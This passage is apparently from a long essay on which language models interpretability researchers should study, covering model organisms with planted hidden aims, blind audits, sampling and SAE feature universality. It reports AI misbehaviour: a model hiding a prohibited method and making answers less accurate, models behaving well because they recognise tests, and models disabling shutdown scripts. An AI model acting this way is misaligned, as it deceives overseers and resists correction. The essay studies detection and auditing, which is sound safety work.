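In the introduction to universality on the Effective Altruism Forum, Strad considers what researchers should do if the hypothesis is false, which would mean that each new model needs its own theory. Strad thinks the reason to study models at all is to detect and stop misalignment, and concludes that finding out which models are "most capable of large-scale misalignment" would become a much higher priority.

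That phrase combines two criteria: how likely a model is to misbehave, and how much harm it could do if it did. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview separates them by pointing out that a model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds. The expected harm per task is

$$\text{chance of an attempt} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{harm if it succeeds}$$

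Suppose a small, careless model attempts something harmful in 1 task out of 100, succeeds in 1% of its attempts, and does 1 unit of harm when it succeeds. A powerful, careful model makes an attempt in only 1 task out of 10,000, but it succeeds half the time and does 100 units of harm when it does. The expected harm per task is 0.0001 units for the small model and 0.005 for the powerful one, so the powerful model is fifty times as dangerous even though it attempts harm a hundredth as often.

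Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was a real case of this. It called the model the best-aligned it had released, by essentially every measure, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared it to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous mountains. Because the model was more reliable, Anthropic's staff also gave it more freedom and checked on it less often.

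Researchers who rank models by potential harm will mostly end up studying frontier models, since the most capable models can usually do the most damage. Ranking by propensity to misbehave can favor other models, but then researchers need a reason to study a model that misbehaves often instead of one that could do more harm.

### Studying a fault where it occurs

The best reason to study these models first is that a mechanism can only be studied in a model that has it. In *Interpretability*, a 2021 call for research proposals, Olah wanted auditors to be able to catch unanticipated safety problems. Olah asked, among other questions, whether a model deliberately deceives its users, for example by producing a statement it internally represents as false. Researchers could analyze every circuit in a scrupulously honest model without learning how such deception works.

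Frequent misbehaviour is also easier to study. If researchers want a hundred clear cases to compare the model's activations during misbehaviour with those at other times, they need about 10,000 runs when the model misbehaves in 1% of them, but about 100 million when it misbehaves in one in a million. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of Mythos Preview covering up its actions in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

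But a well-behaved model may still have hidden problems. Olah warned that a model might behave well in training and fail in a new situation, or even behave well on purpose until training is over. If tests miss this kind of deception, researchers who rank models by observed misbehaviour will prioritise those that misbehave openly over those that hide their aims. Researchers also need well-behaved models for comparison, because a feature that is just as active in them cannot by itself explain why another model misbehaves.

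### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

Researchers can either find misbehaving models or make them. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild* argues for finding them. The essay describes all the existing evidence of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend, as feeling somewhat artificial. In 2024 the author would have expected something related to scheming in about one ordinary run in a million. Experimental results raised that guess to perhaps one in ten thousand, and monitoring real use seemed an inexpensive way to check it.

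In one example from Anthropic, an early version of Mythos Preview accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a method that its instructions prohibited. It then tried to solve the question independently without reporting this, and reasoned that its final answer must not be too accurate. During this and similar episodes, features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active, even where the model's written reasoning was ambiguous.

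Anthropic saw no clear cases of this kind in the final version, so researchers who studied only the released model would have had no cover-up to explain.

An explanation matters because the same behaviour can have different causes. When a model complies with a harmful request in a simulated deployment, Anthropic wants to know whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and went ahead. A developer would probably fix these faults differently. Retraining is expensive and can introduce new problems, as *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) points out, so it is worth finding the cause first.

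In natural cases, nobody knows whether the model was being deceptive. A model that reports a test it never ran may be lying, or it may have lost track of what it did. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that such cases often have many rival explanations, which makes them at least as hard to label as deception in an artificial test. The paper still recommends studying them, because they can cause harm whether or not they count as strategic deception.

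### How to make a model organism

Researchers know how a model organism misbehaves because they planted the behaviour. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) proposed building such models as a new branch of alignment research. At the time there was almost no strong evidence of models deceiving the people who train them. A model that was very good at deception would evade detection, so they wanted to start with models they knew to be deceptive.

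In one of their proposed experiments, every training conversation begins with an instruction to tell the user that the AI hates them. A label indicates whether the model is in training or in real use. The model can reason in a private notepad hidden from the system that scores its answers. That system rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers, so the model scores well only if it ignores the instruction. After training, the researchers switch the label to real use and check whether the model starts to follow the instruction.

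This is very artificial, since the researchers supply the hostile goal themselves. Hubinger and colleagues planned to give the model less and less help, until the misbehaviour appeared in ordinary training or even in training meant to prevent it. The amount of help it needed would indicate how far away the real problem was. In the comments on the proposal, one reader wanted to look for circuits in a misaligned model so that auditors would know what to look for. Another doubted that researchers could learn much about misalignment outside the lab from the early, artificial organisms.

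In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 organisms from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and planted each in two ways. They trained some copies of the model on 6,000 conversations, half showing the behaviour and half ordinary. They trained other copies on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour, and this was enough to make those copies behave that way.

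Many of these copies readily confessed when asked, which made them poor stand-ins for a model that hides its aims. So the team used an automated system to find prompts that drew out confessions, had a language model rewrite the answers to remove them, and trained the copies on the rewritten answers. For half of the copies, the team also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say. With 14 behaviours, two ways to plant them and two ways to hide them, there were 56 copies, all of which still showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

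Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that an organism should also show the behaviour only in the intended circumstances, remain about as capable as the original model, and produce natural text and activations. For instance, they trained a model to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women. They tested it on medical cases with and without the detail meant to trigger the bias, to check that it had not simply learned to give everyone that diagnosis.

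Training on a single behaviour can damage a model's other abilities. To repair some of the damage, Wang and colleagues average the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

Setting $q = 1$ keeps the organism's full behaviour and all the damage, while $q = 0$ restores the original model. The aim is to find a value in between that repairs most of the damage and keeps the behaviour.

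### Blind audits

Because the makers of a model organism know what fault they planted, they can test whether other people can find it. In a blind auditing exercise, the auditors receive the model and some tools but no description of the fault. Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise in 2025 with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had trained it to aim for high scores from the automatic system that rates answers during training, and to conceal this aim. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found the hidden aim. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams' tools included sparse autoencoders.

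An exercise like this tests whether auditors can discover a problem they did not know to look for, but it does not show how often models develop such aims by themselves. It can also measure false alarms if some of the models have no planted fault. In a later exercise at Anthropic, a person working with an automated auditor examined five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They identified the three that the company had trained to undermine it and did not flag the two harmless ones.

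By April 2026, Anthropic had tested its auditing process on model organisms in four exercises. The audits found the misalignment in the earlier exercises but missed it in the most recent one, where the organism misbehaved only in circumstances the audit did not cover. Anthropic's separate monitoring system detected the harmful behaviour. The company took the result as confirmation that its audits can miss behaviour that is rare or absent in the situations they examine.

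People cannot repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. It questioned an organism and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the team counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool generated many fragments of text for the organism to continue, and needed no access to the organism's activations.

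### The need for transfer

Strad's argument starts from the possibility that universality is false, but in that case it is hard to justify studying model organisms. The public doesn't use them, so understanding one protects people only if the findings transfer to the models they do use. The findings won't transfer if every model needs its own theory.

Studying natural misbehaviour avoids this problem when the misbehaving model is widely used, but not when it is a small model that few people use.

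A finding from a model organism has to carry over from one model to another and from planted misbehaviour to the kind that arises by accident. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that the two kinds of misbehaviour might have different mechanisms, so a remedy for the planted kind might not work on the accidental kind. They recommended making organisms in many ways and looking for conclusions that hold for all of them. That would help, but it assumes that what the organisms share also occurs in models that nobody trained to misbehave. *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Planted misalignment is sometimes very easy to detect or remove, which could mean that it is "shallow" in a way that real scheming would not be.

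A developer can narrow the gap between models by making a model organism from the same model it wants to protect. Because the two share a lineage, the developer no longer has to rely on separately trained models being alike. Anthropic has made misaligned variants of Claude Sonnet 4 with a realistic version of its own training process. But it thought Mythos Preview's much greater capability significantly limited how confidently it could apply the findings to that model.

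Making organisms from the most capable models is also more dangerous. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues answered this objection by saying that the models of the time could not do significant harm. In 2026, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would have taken an expert more than ten hours. Researchers who deliberately misalign a model like that must rely on containment. If they use a weaker model instead, they must again rely on their findings transferring to more capable ones.

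### Testing methods instead of drawing conclusions

Supporters can reply that researchers also use model organisms to test methods, which may transfer to other models even when conclusions about a particular model do not. An auditing method that finds planted aims in many different organisms may be worth trying on a new model whose features are unlike any of theirs.

*AuditBench* measured how much different tools helped an automated auditor find faults in models, which is possible only when the faults are already known. SAEs helped little overall, but they did help in some cases. In one organism that opposed AI regulation, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without an SAE and in 8 of 16 with one. With three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs. In an organism that cheated on programming tests, the SAE revealed features for the format of programming problems, but the auditor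 asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A tool can therefore provide a good clue and still not help if the auditor doesn't know how to use it.

This reply assumes that the organisms are realistic tests, but not that universality holds. Szablewski and colleagues found that the way researchers train an organism strongly affects how easily tools can read it, so a high score may be due more to the organism than to the method.

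Testing methods on model organisms also uses money that could pay for studies of real models. In the earlier illustrative budget, 100 units pay for ten full studies at 10 units each. If researchers spend 20 units on model organisms, they can study more than ten real models with the remaining 80 only if better methods bring the cost of a study below 8 units. Better methods could also be worth the money if they detect faults that the old ones miss. Researchers would still have to decide which real models to use them on.

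## The view that models should be sampled or chosen to fit the question

The views so far each rank models by one property: how much they have in common with other models, how capable they are, or how often they misbehave. Some researchers reject any single ranking, because the best model to study depends on what they want to find out. Some of them propose studying a sample of models and stating which wider population it represents, while others propose starting with a safety problem and looking for a model that has it.

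### Samples and populations

Trott borrows a distinction from psychology between research that describes an individual case and research that aims at general conclusions. Interpretability papers usually examine one model or a few, but researchers who hope to find universal circuits want general conclusions. A psychologist who tests a hundred volunteers to learn about people in general has to say which people the volunteers represent. Interpretability researchers likewise have to say which models their sample represents, which is hard because nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would be.

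In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines reviewing a paper in which a researcher finds two attention heads in the fourth layer of a small model that link adjectives to their nouns. Trott asks whether the same heads would do this job in a model retrained from different random weights, a larger model, or one trained on a language other than English. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the literal finding applies only to the model studied. To claim more, the researcher has to name a population, such as all models of this design trained on this text, or all models trained on English.

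Existing models are a poor guide to the models that could exist, because companies and laboratories build them for commercial reasons or for particular research projects, and rarely to cover the range of possible designs. Trott compares this to cognitive science, which long relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries.

*Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2024) also argues that studies of human-like cognition in language models need a population of an appropriate size. How many models are enough depends on the claim. If a share $p$ of a population has a certain circuit, and researchers draw $n$ models at random, the chance that all of them have it is

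$$p^n$$

Finding the circuit in one randomly chosen model is weak evidence that it is common, since a circuit that only 5% of models had would still turn up 5% of the time. If fewer than about 72% of models had the circuit, the chance of finding it in nine out of nine would be below 5%, because $0.72^9$ is about 0.05. Ruling out any share below 95% by the same 5% threshold would take 59 models, all with the circuit.

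Trott wants controlled families of models because they let researchers separate the possible causes of a difference. Pythia, a set of open English-language models built for research, includes nine training runs at each of four small sizes, all on the same data. Suppose a circuit is present in one of the larger of these models and absent from one of the smaller ones. The cause could be size or chance differences in the random starting weights. If all nine models at the larger size have the circuit and none of the nine at the smaller size do, size is a much better explanation than chance. If five of the larger models and four of the smaller ones have it, chance is the much better explanation. Comparing two commercial models can't separate these causes, because the models differ in size, data, design and developer.

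Pythia's developers also released copies of the models from various points in training, which let Trott track when previous-token heads develop. Trott also suggests OLMo 2, another open family, and thinks the field needs many more open models trained under controlled conditions.

### A few familiar families

Much interpretability research uses a handful of open model families, such as GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma and Llama, because most commercial models are closed and it is easier to work where others have already built tools. Researchers who want labelled SAE features without training an SAE, for example, can choose Gemma and use Gemma Scope. Each study of a family makes the next one easier, which tends to keep research concentrated on the same few families. Nearly all of these models are also transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Barez and colleagues list transfer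 beyond transformers as an open problem.

A simple count of models overstates how much evidence they provide when many come from the same family. Pollsters have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. If $n$ models come from families of $m$ models each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between members of the same family, the sample is worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

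independent models. Take an invented correlation of 0.5. Twenty models from two families of ten are then worth 3.6 independent models, while twenty from ten families of two are worth 13.3. A researcher who has studied three sizes of Llama would usually learn more about models in general from a new family than from a fourth size. The 56 organisms in *AuditBench* are an extreme case. They all came from a single Llama model, so they provide varied tests of auditing tools but little evidence about how models differ.

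### Starting from a safety problem

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, leads to a different way of choosing models. The team, led by Neel Nanda, had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks because progress had been disappointing. They urged other researchers to work directly on problems that must be solved before AI reaches human level.

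A project of this kind starts with a goal, such as stopping future models from acting differently when someone tests them. Nobody can study future models yet, so the team looks for a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model whose solution would count as progress towards the goal. The team tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only when these fail.

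This advice about simplicity applies to methods rather than models. Google DeepMind warns against starting from toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, or constructed model organisms, because they are so artificial that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that will not generalise. Good projects on them are possible, but the team expects such projects to show a more convincing link to the goal.

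In a companion post, the Google DeepMind team is most enthusiastic about studying normal language models, and would use model organisms when a question requires them. The team also thinks researchers badly neglect reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Most interpretability methods analyse a single pass through the network, but a reasoning model makes thousands of passes and chooses words partly at random between them.

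This advice implies a minimum model size, because the model has to be capable enough to show the behaviour without special training. It implies no maximum, but experiments run faster on smaller models. It also gives no reason to stay with one model family, so a researcher might use a Llama model for one question and a Gemma model for the next.

Sometimes no existing model suits the question. The team thinks AI systems may eventually reason in vectors instead of words, which would make their reasoning unreadable. Experimental systems of this kind exist, but it is unclear which of them resemble the ones that will matter, so the team thinks researchers can do only limited useful work on them for now.

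### One question, five choices of model

Research on how models represent being tested shows how much the choice of model depends on the approach. This research became urgent in 2025, when Anthropic's alignment tests found a misalignment rate of 0% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted this direction as the model ran, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%.

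| Basis for choosing | Models to study | What the study could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reference panel | Several open models from different developers | Whether they represent tests in corresponding ways, so that a tool made for one might work on others |
| Capability | The newest frontier model | How that model recognises current tests, in time to correct its own audit |
| Misbehaviour | Models that behave worse when they see no sign of a test, or organisms trained to do so | How recognising a test leads to better behaviour |
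| Controlled sample | Many training runs of one family, at several sizes | At what size the representation appears, and how much it varies by chance |
| Fit to the question | An ordinary model that already behaves differently in tests, preferably a small one | Whether a particular method can find and suppress the representation |

Pythia would be a poor choice for the controlled sample. Its small models cannot reliably hold a conversation, let alone behave well in order to pass an alignment test. They might distinguish exam questions from other text, which could be a precursor to that ability, but this would not explain what Sonnet 4.5 did. According to Google DeepMind, people had predicted for years that models would act differently in tests, but before 2025 they had seen little more than models occasionally remarking that they were being tested. A balanced sample of earlier models would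 have contained hardly any examples of the behaviour. Researchers would need a model family that spans the point where the behaviour appears, with several training runs on each side of it, and funding for those runs.

A model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to show the behaviour being studied, is easier to obtain than a model that shows it naturally. Google DeepMind cites work by Hua and colleagues, who trained an open model to recognise and react to evaluations, although awareness produced by such training may differ from awareness that arises naturally.

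Studying the frontier model answers the developer's immediate question, but peralice's contrasting results for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 suggest that the answer may soon be out of date.

Choosing a suitable model does not guarantee a correct conclusion. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability claims often go beyond their evidence, and they separate correlations from the effects of interventions. If a probe can detect from a model's activations whether a prompt is a test, the information is present, but the model might never use it. Lindsey's team went further and changed the activations along a direction, which changed the model's behaviour. This shows that the direction affects behaviour in the situations they tried, but not that the result would hold for new kinds of test.

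The 8% also has a rival explanation. Google DeepMind points out that the direction might have included concepts related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused bad behaviour the model would never otherwise show. The team doubts this but thinks researchers have to check. Subtracting some other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, so the choice of direction mattered. Resolving this requires better controls on the same model, such as subtracting equally large directions unrelated to tests, rather than testing more models.

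### Models that nobody uses

Random sampling can miss the most widely used models, because most models have few users. In the earlier example, researchers had the budget to study ten of 200 models in full. If ten of the 200 account for nearly all use, a random sample of ten has a 59% chance of including none of them.

Supporters of sampling can reply that a sample need not give every model the same chance of being chosen. Researchers could draw models in proportion to their use, or study all ten popular ones and sample from the rest. That would fix the problem, but somebody would still have to decide how much each model matters, which reopens the argument about ranking models.

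A better reply is that researchers study controlled families to learn what makes models alike, so it doesn't matter whether anyone uses the models in them. Trott hopes for a classification of models, something like an evolutionary tree, that researchers could use to predict which pairs of models will share which mechanisms. This would be useful even if automated tools could analyse every new model, since researchers would still need a way to describe the similarities and differences between the results.

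However, the models in these families are much smaller than the ones people use. The Pythia models with nine training runs each range from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and a model with 410 billion parameters is a thousand times larger than the largest of them. A pattern that holds across Pythia's roughly thirtyfold range could easily break down somewhere in that thousandfold gap, particularly for abilities that the small models lack. Trott defends the simple experiment on previous-token heads as a minimum test, because if findings did not generalise even there, there would be little hope that they would in harder cases.

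### Convenience as a source of bias

Researchers who choose models to fit a question can choose only from the models they have access to, so they may reproduce the bias that Trott criticises. A Google DeepMind investigation of one of Google's own models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, shows the risk. The model was solving maths problems, and its instructions said that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did. The team started by reading the model's reasoning, and the model seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

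Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Google DeepMind could not investigate because those models are closed. The explanation was right for Gemini but did not cover the same behaviour in another company's models.

The team could answer that they wanted to know whether Gemini's behaviour was malicious, and they found out. Their companion post recommends this kind of work, gathering evidence about one incident without trying to prove that a model is safe in general. A question about a single model doesn't require a sample of models. But the team's larger goals concern future models, and for those they need their results to generalise.

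They expect interpretability methods to generalise better than facts about particular models. They think most insights about a model that is far from future systems are not directly useful, and that studying it is mainly useful for learning which methods work. But a method can also succeed for reasons peculiar to one model or one test. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives more carefully. Joshi and colleagues regard causal inference as a way to state in advance when success on a proxy task should carry over. Barez and colleagues list as an open problem how faithfully proxies track the real goal.

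Another objection is that researchers can't choose a model to fit a question they haven't thought of yet. In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, one critic asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It advises those who explore freely to start with models and situations that resemble future systems, and to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything they can test.

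Researchers can reduce the bias without a full sample by choosing the first model to fit the question and then repeating the key experiment on models that differ from it in size and developer. A failure would show where the finding stops holding, as the Codex models did for the explanation of shutdown resistance. If the experiment succeeded on two more models, and all three were a random draw, the smallest share of models for which the finding could plausibly hold would rise from 5% to 37%.

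## Whether separately trained models learn the same features and circuits

All four ways of choosing models depend on how much separately trained models have in common. To measure this, researchers must first decide what counts as the same circuit in two models.

### What counts as the same circuit

Induction heads are a good example because researchers have looked for them in many language models. If a story mentions "Ada Quill" and later repeats "Ada", then "Quill" is a good guess for the next word. A transformer can make this guess with two attention heads. A previous-token head in an early layer records in the activations at "Quill" that the word before it was "Ada". At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer searches for a word that followed "Ada" before, finds "Quill", and makes it more likely as the next word.

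Trott proposes five axes along which circuits in two models can correspond. The idea comes from neuroscience. No two brains are alike, but researchers compare their cells by which genes they express, when they fire and which cells they connect to.

| Axis | What has to correspond | Induction heads in different models |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the circuit does, so that disabling it changes both models' behaviour in similar ways | Researchers have found them in models of many sizes |
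| Developmental | When the circuit forms during training | They form at similar points |
| Positional | Which layer it occupies, by number or as a share of the model's depth | They tend to occupy similar relative depths |
| Relational | How it connects to other components | They work together with previous-token heads |
| Configurational | Which region of weight space or activation space it occupies | Trott knew of no test |

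Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary. A match on the other axes strengthens the case that two circuits are the same, and a mismatch can reveal how the models differ. For induction heads, the relational match is weak evidence, because working with a previous-token head is part of the definition.

Induction heads are also an easy case for universality, because copying from earlier in the text directly improves a model's predictions, so training pushes every language model towards it. A circuit for concealing a mistake has no direct connection to predicting the next word, so separately trained models might well develop different ones.

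Trott tested the developmental and positional axes by measuring previous-token heads in 36 small Pythia models, nine training runs at each of four sizes. At 16 points in each model's training, Trott gave it ten English stories of about 1,000 words and measured how much attention each head directed to the preceding token. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, a head's score is

$$R = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A(i,\,i-1)$$

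where $A(i,\,i-1)$ is the share of attention that the head directs from token $i$ to the one before it. A head that always attended only to the previous token would score 1.

The timing was very consistent. The strongest head's score typically rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of the way through training. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variation in that score. The average correlation between two models' training histories was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly, so these correlations are less impressive than they sound. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and reached higher scores.

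The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, which has six layers, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, they showed only a weak tendency to peak in the middle layers.

Trott measured where the heads direct attention, which does not show what the model uses them for. All 36 models also learned from the same text, so the experiment tests only whether findings hold across random seeds (the random choices at the start of training) and model sizes.

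### Earlier evidence from toy tasks and single neurons

Chughtai and colleagues found that their small networks differed in which representations of the reshuffles they used, how many they used, and the order in which these developed. In the network they studied most closely, one representation appeared after about 250 passes through the training data and the other after about 50,000. Previous-token heads varied far less between models. A plausible reason is that several representations solve the toy task equally well, whereas a language model has no good substitute for information about the previous word.

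Research on clock arithmetic seemed to show that networks can also differ in their general method. Researchers already knew of one method, called the Clock, which combines two rotations. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that networks of very similar design often use another, called the Pizza, which averages the two numbers' positions on a circle and works out the answer from the midpoint. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could cause a sudden switch from one method to the other.

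Later work found that these methods are much more alike than they seemed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as versions of one procedure. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers at regular intervals, such as roughly every fourth number, and together the groups single out one answer. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues gathered all the neurons that contribute to one representation and studied the shape they form together. Across hundreds of circuits, they found equivalent shapes and the same algorithm in both kinds of network.

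These researchers reached a different conclusion because they compared whole groups of neurons, which can match across two networks even when the individual neurons differ.

Single neurons rarely match even in very similar language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. Over 100 million tokens, they correlated each neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four. They then subtracted the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons, and called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons were universal, as were 4.16% of neurons in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia 160M.

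The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Some responded to a particular letter, one to a comma in the preceding token, and another to medical text. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 has no deep justification. But lowering it enough to count most neurons as universal, rather than 1%, would probably let in much weaker matches.

How much this counts against universality depends on whether neurons are the right units, which is disputed. Two models can share a feature without sharing a single neuron if networks represent features as directions spread across many neurons. But if Cammarata is right that most neurons can be understood on their own, the low share is stronger evidence against universality. It would mean that separately trained models do much the same work with differently specialised neurons, and that researchers would have to label each model's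 neurons separately.

### How researchers match SAE features

Because single neurons match so rarely, researchers now mostly compare the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find. Features from two SAEs trained on the same model are directions in the same space, so researchers can compare them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. This doesn't work for separately trained models, because their coordinates differ. Researchers instead run both models on the same text and check whether two features are active on the same tokens.

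Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared the activations of two small language models that had different architectures but were trained on the same collection of text. One was Pythia 160M, a transformer. The other was a Mamba model, which has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token. The team trained an SAE on every layer of each model, ran both models on a million tokens, and looked for the Mamba feature whose activations correlated best with those of each Pythia feature.

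Pythia features had an average correlation of 0.74 with their best matches in Mamba, and for more than 30% of them the correlation was above 0.95. Matching features were also at similar relative depths. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so a feature in Pythia's fourth layer usually had its counterpart around Mamba's eighth.

To interpret the average, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller differences.

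| What differs from the original Pythia SAEs | Average best correlation | Shortfall from a perfect match |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random seed of the SAEs | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| The random seed of the Pythia model, with new SAEs | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| The architecture, with new SAEs | 0.74 | 0.26 |

Most of the shortfall in correlation appears even when both SAEs analyse the same model. Retraining the model adds 0.05 to the shortfall, and changing its architecture adds another 0.02. Correlations do not add up exactly, but roughly three-quarters of the apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba seems to come from the SAEs.

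The comparison may slightly overstate how similar Mamba's features are to Pythia's. Each Pythia feature had about 590,000 possible matches in Mamba but only about 295,000 in the second Pythia model, and a larger pool makes a good match by chance more likely.

The average also doesn't show that simple features tended to match more closely than complex ones. Features with near-perfect matches usually responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. More complex features often had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because the two features responded to the same theme but to different degrees. Those with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable.

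Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the features' complexity and found that complex features matched less well across models. This tendency was weaker between two SAEs on the same model, so the SAEs probably do not explain all of the difference between models in their complex features, which are the ones safety researchers care about most.

The same team replaced activations along chosen paths in Mamba, observed how the prediction changed, and found an induction circuit centred on the running state in layer 17 of 24. In the "Ada Quill" example, a step that mixes neighbouring tokens combines "Ada" with "Quill", and the model stores the pair one position late, at the word after "Quill". The circuit does the same job as in a transformer and has a similar structure, though Wang and colleagues describe the resemblance without measuring it. Researchers who looked only for attention heads would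 have missed this circuit.

### Features that change with the SAE's random seed

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) seems to contradict these results. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other, maximizing the average similarity across pairs.

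An SAE has one direction for detecting each feature and another for adding it back when it rebuilds the activations. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if both directions matched the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, shared 30%.

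Training more SAEs reduced the problem only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases. So any one SAE misses some features that researchers would want to know about.

Both SAEs in each comparison were trained on the same model, so these figures are not evidence that models differ, but they do make it harder to compare models. If two SAEs trained on the same model share only 42% of their features, then 42% overlap between two different models is as much as researchers could expect. A figure for features shared between models is therefore hard to interpret without a same-model baseline.

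The type of SAE helps to explain why Wang and colleagues found more agreement. They used an older type, which penalises the sum of the features' strengths. Paulo and Belrose's headline figures come from TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. The older type was more stable in Paulo and Belrose's own comparison. The papers also measure agreement differently, and an average correlation can be high even if many features fall below a strict threshold.

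Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that do not reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features appeared in at least 95% of the runs, while about 10% appeared in 5% of them or fewer.

The features that rarely reappeared were active less than half as often as the stable ones and mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many to make up for their rarity. This result is an average over ordinary text, so it does not rule out a rare feature that matters a great deal in a dangerous situation.

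The unstable features also shared a region of activation space that was similar from run to run. Two runs can describe the same region using different directions, just as two surveyors can map the same field when one measures distances north and east and the other measures them north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial activations containing features they had planted. Features with their own directions reappeared almost every time, while 20 features packed into a single plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

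An SAE might also find stable features because of how SAEs work. To check, the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of its features could still score well. So a plausible description is not good evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, though reappearance across seeds is better evidence.

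Most of the disagreement between these studies therefore comes from the SAEs. Researchers can reduce it by using older types of SAE, which are more stable but reconstruct activations less accurately, or by training a single dictionary on several models at once. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and kept those most likely to reappear, which made the dictionary more stable with almost no loss of accuracy. Longer training also helped, but about 8% of features remained unstable even after 10 billion tokens.

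The problem could be worse for frontier models, because large models need very large dictionaries, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries had less in common with each other.

### Comparing whole representations

Researchers can also compare two models' activations as a whole, without dividing them into features. They give both models the same inputs and check whether inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) used such comparisons to argue that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images.

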